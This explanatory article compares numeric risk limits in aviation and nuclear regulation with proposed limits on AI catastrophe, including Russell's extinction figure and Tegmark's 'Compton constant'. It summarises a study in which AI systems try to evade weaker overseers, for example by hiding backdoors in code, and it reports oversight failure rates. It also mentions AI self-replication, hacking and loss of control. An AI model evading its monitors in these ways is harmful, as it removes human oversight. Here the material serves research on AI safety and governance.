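# Proposed numeric limits on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

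## Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

A risk limit is the highest level of risk, combining likelihood and severity, that a regulator or company will accept from an activity. Regulators of nuclear reactors, airliners, dangerous cargoes and rocket launches have set numeric limits for decades. More recently, several researchers and institutes have proposed numeric limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. These limits would cap the probability or expected size of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help or the escape of a system from human control.

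AI developers have relied mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk limits. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. An example could be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Such a threshold does not specify the probability that anyone will die. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, described risk limits as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

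Some proposals for AI set a firm limit, while others give a method for finding one, or a figure that only illustrates the method. The nuclear and aviation limits also differ in status, and writers on AI who borrow them do not always notice.

### The parts of a limit

A numeric limit has four parts: a harm, a probability, a unit of exposure and a scope. In the best-known aviation figure, the harm is a failure that kills two or more people, the probability is one in a billion, the unit of exposure is an hour of flight, and the scope is a single kind of failure in the aircraft's systems. Changing any of the four changes how strict the limit is. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per hour becomes nearly a 1% chance per year for a machine that runs day and night, because a year has 8,760 hours.

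It is easy to overlook which hazards a risk limit covers. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They then replaced the three with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all the hazards together. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the total hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million, although the new limit is more than three times as high as each old one.

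Two imaginary chemical plants, each with 10,000 neighbours, show why regulators need more than one measure of risk. Accidents at the first plant kill one neighbour about every hundred years. The second has no small fatal accidents, but each year it has a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that would kill all 10,000.

*Individual risk*, the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person, is one in a million at both plants. *Expected harm*, which is probability multiplied by severity, is also the same at both, at 0.01 deaths per year. The plants differ in *societal risk*, the yearly chance that one event kills at least a given number of people. The chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is zero at the first plant and one in a million at the second.

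Regulators who set limits on societal risk often use an *F-N curve*, a graph that plots the number of deaths, N, against how often events that kill N or more people may happen. Suppose one plant has an accident that kills one person every hundred years, and another has an accident that kills 10,000 people every million years. If the limit line allows one death per hundred years and cuts the permitted frequency tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, both plants just pass. A steeper line, which cuts the frequency a hundredfold at each step, allows 10,000 deaths only once in ten billion years, and the second plant misses it by a factor of 10,000. The choice of slope is therefore a moral judgment about how much worse one great disaster is than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

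*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. If the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 1.0% without a certain AI model and 1.2% with it, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline for each new model includes its predecessors, five releases that each add 0.2 points can double a 1.0% risk even though each one meets a marginal limit of 0.25 points.

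*ALARP*, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an operator to keep cutting risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose a regulator values the prevention of one death at £2 million. A £3 million valve that should prevent one death fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it because the cost is only moderately out of proportion. ALARP would not require a £200 million containment wall with the same expected effect. The principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974. Critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for stifling innovation.

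### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the maker of a transport aeroplane to show that every catastrophic failure condition in the aircraft's systems is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, and it is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on ways to comply, equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The requirement is in a regulation that the FAA revised in the same month through *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

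The figure is the strictest in a series of limits that tighten as the consequences of a failure get worse. A "major" condition, which might cause injuries and leaves the crew with much more work, may have a probability of around 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour. For a "hazardous" condition, which could kill a small number of people, the limit is 1 in 10 million.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately, though people often quote it as a limit on crashes. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. The calculation also excludes several ways of losing an aircraft, including weakness in the main structure, poor basic handling and a burst engine rotor, which other rules cover.

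The derivation starts from the accident record. When regulators first looked for a rational figure, the record suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes, with roughly 10% of those due to the aircraft's systems. That gives one system-caused accident per 10 million hours, and the regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse. This is the account Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, gives of the European version of the rule. The last step is a division. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may use up a hundredth of the budget:

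1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour.

Accounts of the starting point differ. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article in Vertical, puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at about four accidents per million hours from all causes. At that rate, aircraft systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target required a fourfold improvement. The two rates may count different sets of accidents. Either way, the limit for each catastrophic failure condition is a round number close to what aviation had already achieved, divided by an assumed count of such conditions. An aircraft with 500 of them, each at its limit, would have five times the risk allowed by the overall budget.

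A successful type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 75 million flight-hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour then has about a 7.5% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. This fits the FAA's verbal definition, which says the event is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

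No manufacturer can fly a billion hours to check that a design meets the limit, so engineers break the catastrophe into combinations of lesser failures whose rates they know, and multiply the probabilities. In one of the FAA's worked examples, an active failure has a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, or 2.5 in 10 million over a 2.5-hour flight. It is dangerous only if a second, hidden failure is already present. The hidden failure has a rate of 4 in a million per hour and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present is 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in a billion. The design still does not comply, because a separate criterion caps the probability of the hidden failure at 1 in 1,000.

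The example is typical in that the FAA puts little weight on the numeric limit alone. It does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions. Manufacturers must justify their data and assumptions. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not make the design acceptable. The values date from the Concorde programme, and the FAA has kept them because it judges that they and the design rules together have achieved acceptable safety in service.

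### The American nuclear safety goals

Reactor regulators turned to numeric limits later. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without defining the term, and for two decades nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a power reactor. The first study to calculate that risk appeared in 1975, but American regulatory staff had already suggested a limit in 1973. They proposed that a serious accident, defined as one that exceeded certain radiation doses, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 an official advisory committee on reactor safety suggested the same limit for a much worse accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

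The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to turn these suggestions into a programme. It held workshops with industry and public interest groups, published a draft policy for comment in 1982, ran a two-year trial and adopted the final policy in 1986. The policy statement had not changed by August 2025, when the NRC published a history of it, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

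The policy sets two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and its risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives are used to judge whether plants meet these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

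Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new reactor types converts these percentages to yearly probabilities of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. These probabilities imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer. The Commission defended the 0.1% as low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a higher ratio would not necessarily mean a significant risk.

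Both objectives limit individual risk. In 1985 the advisory committee described the cancer objective this way because it does not depend on how many people an accident affects. A plant beside a city and one beside a village can therefore meet the same percentage with very different death tolls. The committee's 1980 trial version also capped total deaths, and it weighted an accident with many early deaths more heavily than the same number of deaths spread across small accidents. Around the same time, General Atomic, a reactor company, offered two possible societal limits. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1, a difference the company presented as a policy choice. The final goals contain no numeric societal limit.

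In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. That omission matters for applying the method to AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns. The goals also don't cover land contamination. NRC staff raised the possibility of adding a goal for it in 1997, in 2000 and after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the Commission decided against it each time.

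Calculating deaths among a plant's neighbours means modelling weather, evacuation and the spread of radioactive material, so the NRC also uses simpler measures of earlier stages in an accident. One is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged, which has a benchmark of 1 in 10,000. An industry group that proposed the same number in 1981 wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across all reactors. A hundred reactors exactly at the benchmark would have one core-damage accident per century on average. Core damage does not necessarily cause public deaths, since the containment building may hold, as it largely did at Three Mile Island.

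Secondary sources misreport the next figure, for the release of radioactive material. The 1986 policy proposed that staff examine a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". The staff spent years on a definition and reported in 1993 that, at that frequency, any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to stand in for. The Commission let them stop. In 1997 the staff turned instead to the frequency of a large *early* release, one that occurs before people nearby can evacuate. They set its guideline at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the value they estimated was needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths.

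In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that the uncertainties in risk calculations were too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. An NRC staff paper describes the policy on these objectives as "not a regulation", though one that influenced regulatory actions. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of sectors by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, nonetheless states that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage risk below 1 in 10,000 and a large-release risk below 1 in a million. The agency's record also does not support the second number as a working standard.

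The agency uses these numbers to judge whether its rules are strict enough and whether a proposed requirement would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants. If a plant is above the core damage or early release guideline, its operator should propose licence changes based on risk calculations only if they don't raise the figure. Makers of newer reactors have adopted a core damage target ten times stricter, 1 in 100,000. The Commission applauded the target but declined to make it a requirement.

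### Britain's two lines, and the spread among regulators

In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", according to Koessler and colleagues, who cite the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Between these limits, the operator has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A plant that exposes its nearest neighbour to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year falls in this range, so whether it is approved depends on what further safeguards would cost.

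For this reason, Behrens and Özcan describe numerical limits as less important in the British system than in the American one. The British operator submits a safety case, a structured argument that lists the hazards and explains why reducing the risk further would be disproportionately expensive, and the regulator judges each site separately. The two countries' figures are close. The American objective for prompt death, 5 in 10 million, is just below the lower British line, and the objective for cancer is just above it.

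Regulators in other fields have also settled near one in a million a year for individual risk, partly because they copy one another. They have not reached a similar agreement on large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, which found that the yearly probability regulators accept for an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000.

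Both ends of that range come from European regulators. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the same two limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but 100 times the level the Swiss treated as unacceptable. Scope may explain some of the gap, since a limit for one tunnel ought to be stricter than a limit for a whole class of traffic, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The survey therefore offers no single accepted probability of disaster to apply to AI, and the events it covers are small compared with those the AI proposals address.

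### Who set these limits, and what they could check

In all of these cases a public body chose the number. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals and found that in each, government agencies define the acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet it, and inspectors return to check. In AI they found mostly voluntary commitments by developers, with loosely defined triggers and no mandatory, ongoing external oversight. They also observe that strict regulation often came late and after a disaster. The United States wrote safety procedures for its federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

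Nuclear and aviation accidents also do most of their harm within a limited area. An airliner crash can kill the people on board and those on the ground where it falls. The NRC could set its limits for the areas within one mile and ten miles of a plant because most of the dangerous exposure would occur there. A harmful use of an AI system could occur anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may not need a territorial boundary. A limit per reactor also assumes that an accident at one reactor leaves the others intact, and an expected rate of one accident per century is meaningful only if society survives each accident. Proposals that concern human extinction cannot assume that society would survive.

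Regulators in both industries could also compare their numeric targets with experience, but aviation had much more of it. Aviation had accident rates per flight-hour before it had a target, and every year of service adds to the record. Nuclear power had far fewer accidents to learn from and relied more on calculation. When the Commission reviewed a sample of plant studies in 1990, the plants did better than the health objectives required, but those results were also estimates. In 1987, the advisory committee had warned about variable data, poorly understood physics and "inevitable incompleteness in analysis", but it still thought regulators were better off with the goals than without them.

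That judgment rested on decades of records for pumps, valves and pipes. For frontier AI, Koessler and colleagues found little incident data and underdeveloped models of how harm would occur. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

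## Limits on the chance of extinction proposed by Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, borrows from nuclear regulation. He proposes that the yearly chance of human extinction from AI should be no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. This limit is rough, and he has stated it mostly in talks and interviews. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a system far more capable than people, but he sets no limit on that probability.

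Russell gave his full argument to the journalist Damian Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, in late 2025. He starts from a one in ten million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he treats as the level society accepts. Extinction would be far worse, so he sets its acceptable chance ten to a hundred times lower. He compares this limit with estimates from the heads of AI companies, who have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

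### How the figure developed, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Russell was already arguing for the nuclear approach, but he did not propose a numeric limit on the chance of extinction. That July he told the US Senate that nobody yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he instead proposed banning specific behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers.

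Russell cited the nuclear figure two months later at a House of Lords hearing. According to the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he described a regulator that requires the provider to show a failure rate of one in 10 million years and otherwise refuses permission to build. He wanted AI developers to guarantee that a system would not replicate itself, which he thought they could not do, but he attached no probability to that guarantee. His statement to a Senate forum that December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), again put the burden of proof on developers without giving a number.

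By December 2025, Russell was giving a figure for extinction. On 2 December he testified before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman over OpenAI's move to for-profit status. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk people would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He compared it there with the background risk from "asteroids and so on", not with meltdowns. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast from the same month, gives the same figure. So does Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an account of a January 2026 webinar in which he qualified the figure with "perhaps".

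The other numbers in Russell's argument vary. Tanit Koch reported in *Germansplaining* that, at a conference in Munich, Russell gave the accepted chance of a meltdown as one in a million, ten times his usual figure, but still gave one in 100 million for extinction. If he had calculated the extinction figure from the meltdown figure, it should have changed too. It seems more likely that he holds the extinction figure independently and uses reactors or asteroids to make it easier to understand.

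At the AI summit in Delhi, Russell urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In the webinar, he suggested that society might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month. Extinction is the consequence for which he has given a probability.

### From a meltdown to extinction

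Russell's figure of one in ten million is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, which is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a hundred times stricter than the target for newer reactors. It is closer to what designers calculate for some of the latest models. Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at roughly 5 in 10 million a year. The actual rate of severe core damage has been higher than any of these figures, at about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Five large power reactors have suffered it, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide.

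Russell also doesn't say whether his limit applies to each AI model or to all of them together. Nuclear targets apply to each reactor, and the world has about 440 reactors. If each had a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about one in 23,000 per year. A limit on extinction makes most sense as a total for the whole world, because extinction can happen only once. If regulators applied a limit of one in 100 million to each AI model, a hundred models at the limit could together pose a risk of one in a million.

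If Russell had started from the American benchmark of one in 10,000 and reduced it by the same factor of ten to a hundred, his limit on extinction would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. He would presumably reject that as far too lax, which again suggests that the limit he actually proposed depends little on the nuclear figure.

The reduction for severity is harder to defend. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit ten to a hundred times lower fits an event that kills ten to a hundred times as many people. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the meltdown in the comparison would have to kill between 82 million and 820 million. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to that accident. If the limit for 4,000 deaths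 is one in ten million a year, the proportional limit for extinction is about one in 20 trillion a year.

British regulators have a criterion for large accidents that allows a more careful version of this calculation. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Extended in inverse proportion to deaths, the criterion gives:

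1 in 5,000 × 50 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 820 billion per year.

That limit is about one in a trillion, and some 8,000 times stricter than one in 100 million. The Executive never meant its criterion for 50 deaths to apply to billions, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the limit falls in simple proportion as deaths rise. With a steeper F-N line, on which the limit falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, it would be around one in 130 billion billion.

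An extinction risk of one in 100 million a year means about 82 expected deaths a year, compared with one per century under the extended British criterion. Both figures count only people now alive. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it also prevents all future generations would want an even lower limit.

Russell's limit is strict, however, when measured by individual risk. Each person's yearly chance of dying in an AI-caused extinction would be one in 100 million, a hundred times below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. A regulator who looked only at individual risk could permit a one in a million chance of extinction each year, or 8,200 expected deaths a year. Few people would find that acceptable, I suspect because most of us think losing everyone at once is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

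The asteroid comparison supports his number better than the reactor comparison does. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet is about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million a year. The argument would be that people already live with a risk of this size and AI should not add noticeably to it. But Ord put the total risk from all natural hazards at one in 10,000 per century, mostly because of supervolcanoes. If "and so on" includes volcanoes, a limit that matched the total natural risk would be a hundred times looser.

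The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined claims about the safety of particle colliders in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). He argued that consistency with established policy on radiation hazards would require a risk no higher than about one in 10 billion a year, even if future lives were given no weight. The possible limits therefore range from one in a million to below one in a trillion, depending on which existing practice a person extends and how. Russell's figure falls within that range, but it is a judgement that the nuclear analogy does not determine.

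The analogy can also be used more modestly, to set an upper bound on the tolerable risk of extinction. This avoids the scaling problem, though it leaves open how far below the bound the limit should be. Engineers already demand very low probabilities of failure where much less is at stake, and the tolerable chance of extinction can hardly be higher than the tolerable chance of losing one structure. The American code for highway bridges sets a target failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or about 3 in a million a year. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier worked out that a storm of a strength expected about every 16 years could bring down the new Citicorp Center in New York if a power cut disabled its damper, so crews worked at night to weld reinforcements onto the joints.

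### How far the estimates exceed the limit

Russell's claim that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous comes from dividing a probability with no stated period by a limit per year. Whitworth lists estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, none with a date by which the catastrophe would happen, so the ratio depends on how many years the estimates cover. The table compares the yearly chance, assumed constant over the period, with both ends of Russell's range.

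| Period the estimate covers | Excess over the limit if the estimate is 10% | Excess over the limit if the estimate is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 million to 100 million times | 25 million to 250 million times |
| 10 years | about 1 million to 10 million times | about 3 million to 30 million times |
| 100 years | about 100,000 to 1 million times | about 300,000 to 3 million times |

His published ratio matches a 10% chance spread over a century. According to Koch, he said in Munich that the world was off by a factor of 10 million, which matches a 10% chance within a single year. Most people who give such estimates seem to be thinking of years or decades, so the middle row is probably the fairest reading. On that reading, the ratio in the interview is too low.

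The estimates also concern systems that do not exist yet. In Nathan Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says company heads give a 10, 20, 25 or even 50% chance of extinction if they succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. Such a forecast does not show that a chatbot already on sale exceeds the limit. At the Lords hearing in 2023, Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, said he saw no existential risk from large language models on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change. Russell replied that he "would not completely disagree" about the models of that time, though he thought they were a piece of the puzzle.

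If the companies' own estimates are anywhere near right, the risk is still far above every limit discussed here. A 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year, roughly a thousand times the loosest limit, one in a million a year. Whether the limit should be one in 100 million or one in a trillion will matter only when somebody can make a credible case for a risk that low. Until then, the important question is how reliable the estimates are, and Russell himself does not claim that they are very reliable. In his pre-trial testimony, he could not say where the widely quoted numbers came from, and he described one of them as a best guess. His point was that nothing the experts say gives a reason to think the risk is close to acceptable.

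### The companies' reply

According to Russell, AI companies answer that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, and that governments therefore may not impose one. Stellar Moments quotes him as responding that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations" or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. Russell is paraphrasing the companies and does not name any of them.

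Russell had described an earlier version of the exchange in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* In that version, the companies added that China would take over the world if regulators insisted on high-confidence statements about safety. Russell answered that the companies chose the technology that creates the difficulty, and that it is their problem, not the human race's. He compared them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the breeders have none, because they don't know how the birds work and the birds keep eating people.

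The precedents support Russell's view of who should bear the burden of proof more than they support a numeric requirement. In his testimony to the House of Lords, the nuclear regulator rejects any design that cannot meet the number. The NRC is less strict and does not make its numerical objectives a condition for a licence. Drug regulators weigh the benefits and harms that appear in trials, and do not hold every medicine to one fixed probability of death.

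If nobody can calculate the risk of present systems, a limit of one in 100 million amounts to a ban on them once extinction becomes a serious possibility. Russell accepts this. He told the Senate that if a provider cannot show that its system meets the safety criteria, "so be it", and he suggested in the webinar that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI. He would prefer systems built from parts that engineers understand, with mathematical proofs about their behaviour that computer chips could check before running the software. He said in 2024 that such systems were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

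In the meantime, Russell wants regulators to enforce "red lines", behaviours so plainly unacceptable that a system showing them must come off the market. His examples include self-replication, breaking into computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not do these things. He would also require an off switch and a detector that users cannot remove. Inspectors could check compliance with such rules far more easily than they could check a probability of extinction, but Russell calls the rules necessary and not sufficient. He described to the Lords one route to extinction in which chatbots gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fight a nuclear war. This could happen without any system copying itself or hacking anything.

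A numeric requirement also gives developers an incentive to produce fake low probabilities, backed by clever experiments. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same trick defeats all three, the chance is one in 1,000. Russell contrasted AI with aviation at the Lords hearing, noting that when seagulls bring down one aircraft, other seagulls do not start copying them, whereas an attack that works on one copy of a program works on the rest.

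Possible errors in the calculation also limit how low a risk a safety case can demonstrate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that an estimate of a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If a safety case puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% in that event, then the overall risk is about one in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's limit. Confirming from experience that the rate is below one in 100 million a year, with 95% confidence, would take some 300 million years without an extinction. To avoid relying on the calculation alone, aviation regulators impose design rules that apply whatever its result, and a regulator of AI would probably need similar rules alongside any numeric limit.

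### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium research, reportedly set a limit on the chance of destroying the world. In the summer of 1942, his colleague Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea and spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton in person. Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that they agreed to give up the bomb unless they could reliably conclude that it would not ignite the air or the sea, but he gave no probability there.

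The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some retellings give the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

H. C. Dudley repeated the story in a 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied there the following year. He denied that any such probability had existed and said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

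The best-known technical report on the question fits Bethe's version better than Buck's. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to a heated region of air with the energy the region would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. Compton scattering provided a further margin. Such a comparison gives a safety margin, not a probability. But the report dates from a year after the first nuclear test, so it is weak evidence of what anyone told Compton during the war. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also recommended further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

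Compton may have meant the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, or Buck may have turned a loose remark into a figure. If Compton did mean the chance of a mistake, nobody could have shown it was as low as three in a million. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield.

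Taken at face value, Compton's limit is looser than Russell's. It allowed a risk of three in a million for a single decision, as much as Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would allow in 300 years. With a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945, it meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths. American engineers now use the same number for the yearly chance that a highway bridge fails.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

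In May 2025 Tegmark called on companies trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI superior to people in every respect, to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that humanity will lose control of it. He told the *Guardian* that companies had to work out the percentage and that feeling good about their systems was not enough. He expected that if several companies arrived at similar numbers, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules. He estimated that the probability was above 90% for a race to build such systems.

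The research behind the proposal is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark, all at MIT. Scalable oversight is the plan to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The study models this as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past the overseer, and rates both with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

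The researchers first asked how skill at each role depends on a model's general ability. They assumed that skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has mastered the task. After trying the approach on a version of the simple game Nim, they had language models play Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. Mafia is a party game of deception. In Debate, one model argues for a correct answer and another for a wrong one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that its opponent has hidden in a program.

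They then used the fitted curves to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. For a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The chances fell further as this gap grew.

Adding links to the chain helps only up to a point, because each link is another chance to fail. In a simplified case, suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable. If it supervises a system 400 points stronger in a single step, it succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%. If the overseer has no such advantage, extra links only lower the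 chance of success.

These results do not establish the probability of losing control of the planet. Success at Mafia or Debate is a loose proxy for supervising a superintelligence, the researchers chose the 400-point gap, and a real developer could add other protections, such as restricting what the system can reach. Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but he relies on his own judgement to extend the results of those games to the fate of the earth. The study is more useful for showing that researchers can measure how one proposed safeguard weakens as the gap in ability grows. It also gives companies that rely on the safeguard specific results to rebut.

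Tegmark has not set a maximum for the Compton constant in the paper or in his call to the companies. He cites Compton's calculation as a precedent but does not adopt three in a million as the limit for AI. A company that calculated a 5% chance of losing control could therefore publish the number, as he asks, and carry on. Even the most favourable result in the paper, a 48% failure rate in Debate, is about 160,000 times Compton's limit.

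## Early calls for Anthropic to state a numeric limit

Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023, and critics soon asked it to state how much risk it was willing to accept. Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued that a safety policy needs to state a probability and severity of harm, but he gave figures only to illustrate the form such a limit would take. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, did not propose a single limit either, but it cited limits from other industries, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year for events that kill 1,000 people or more.

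Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by their abilities and promised stronger safeguards at each level. A model would reach ASL-3, for example, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for autonomous action. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for one.

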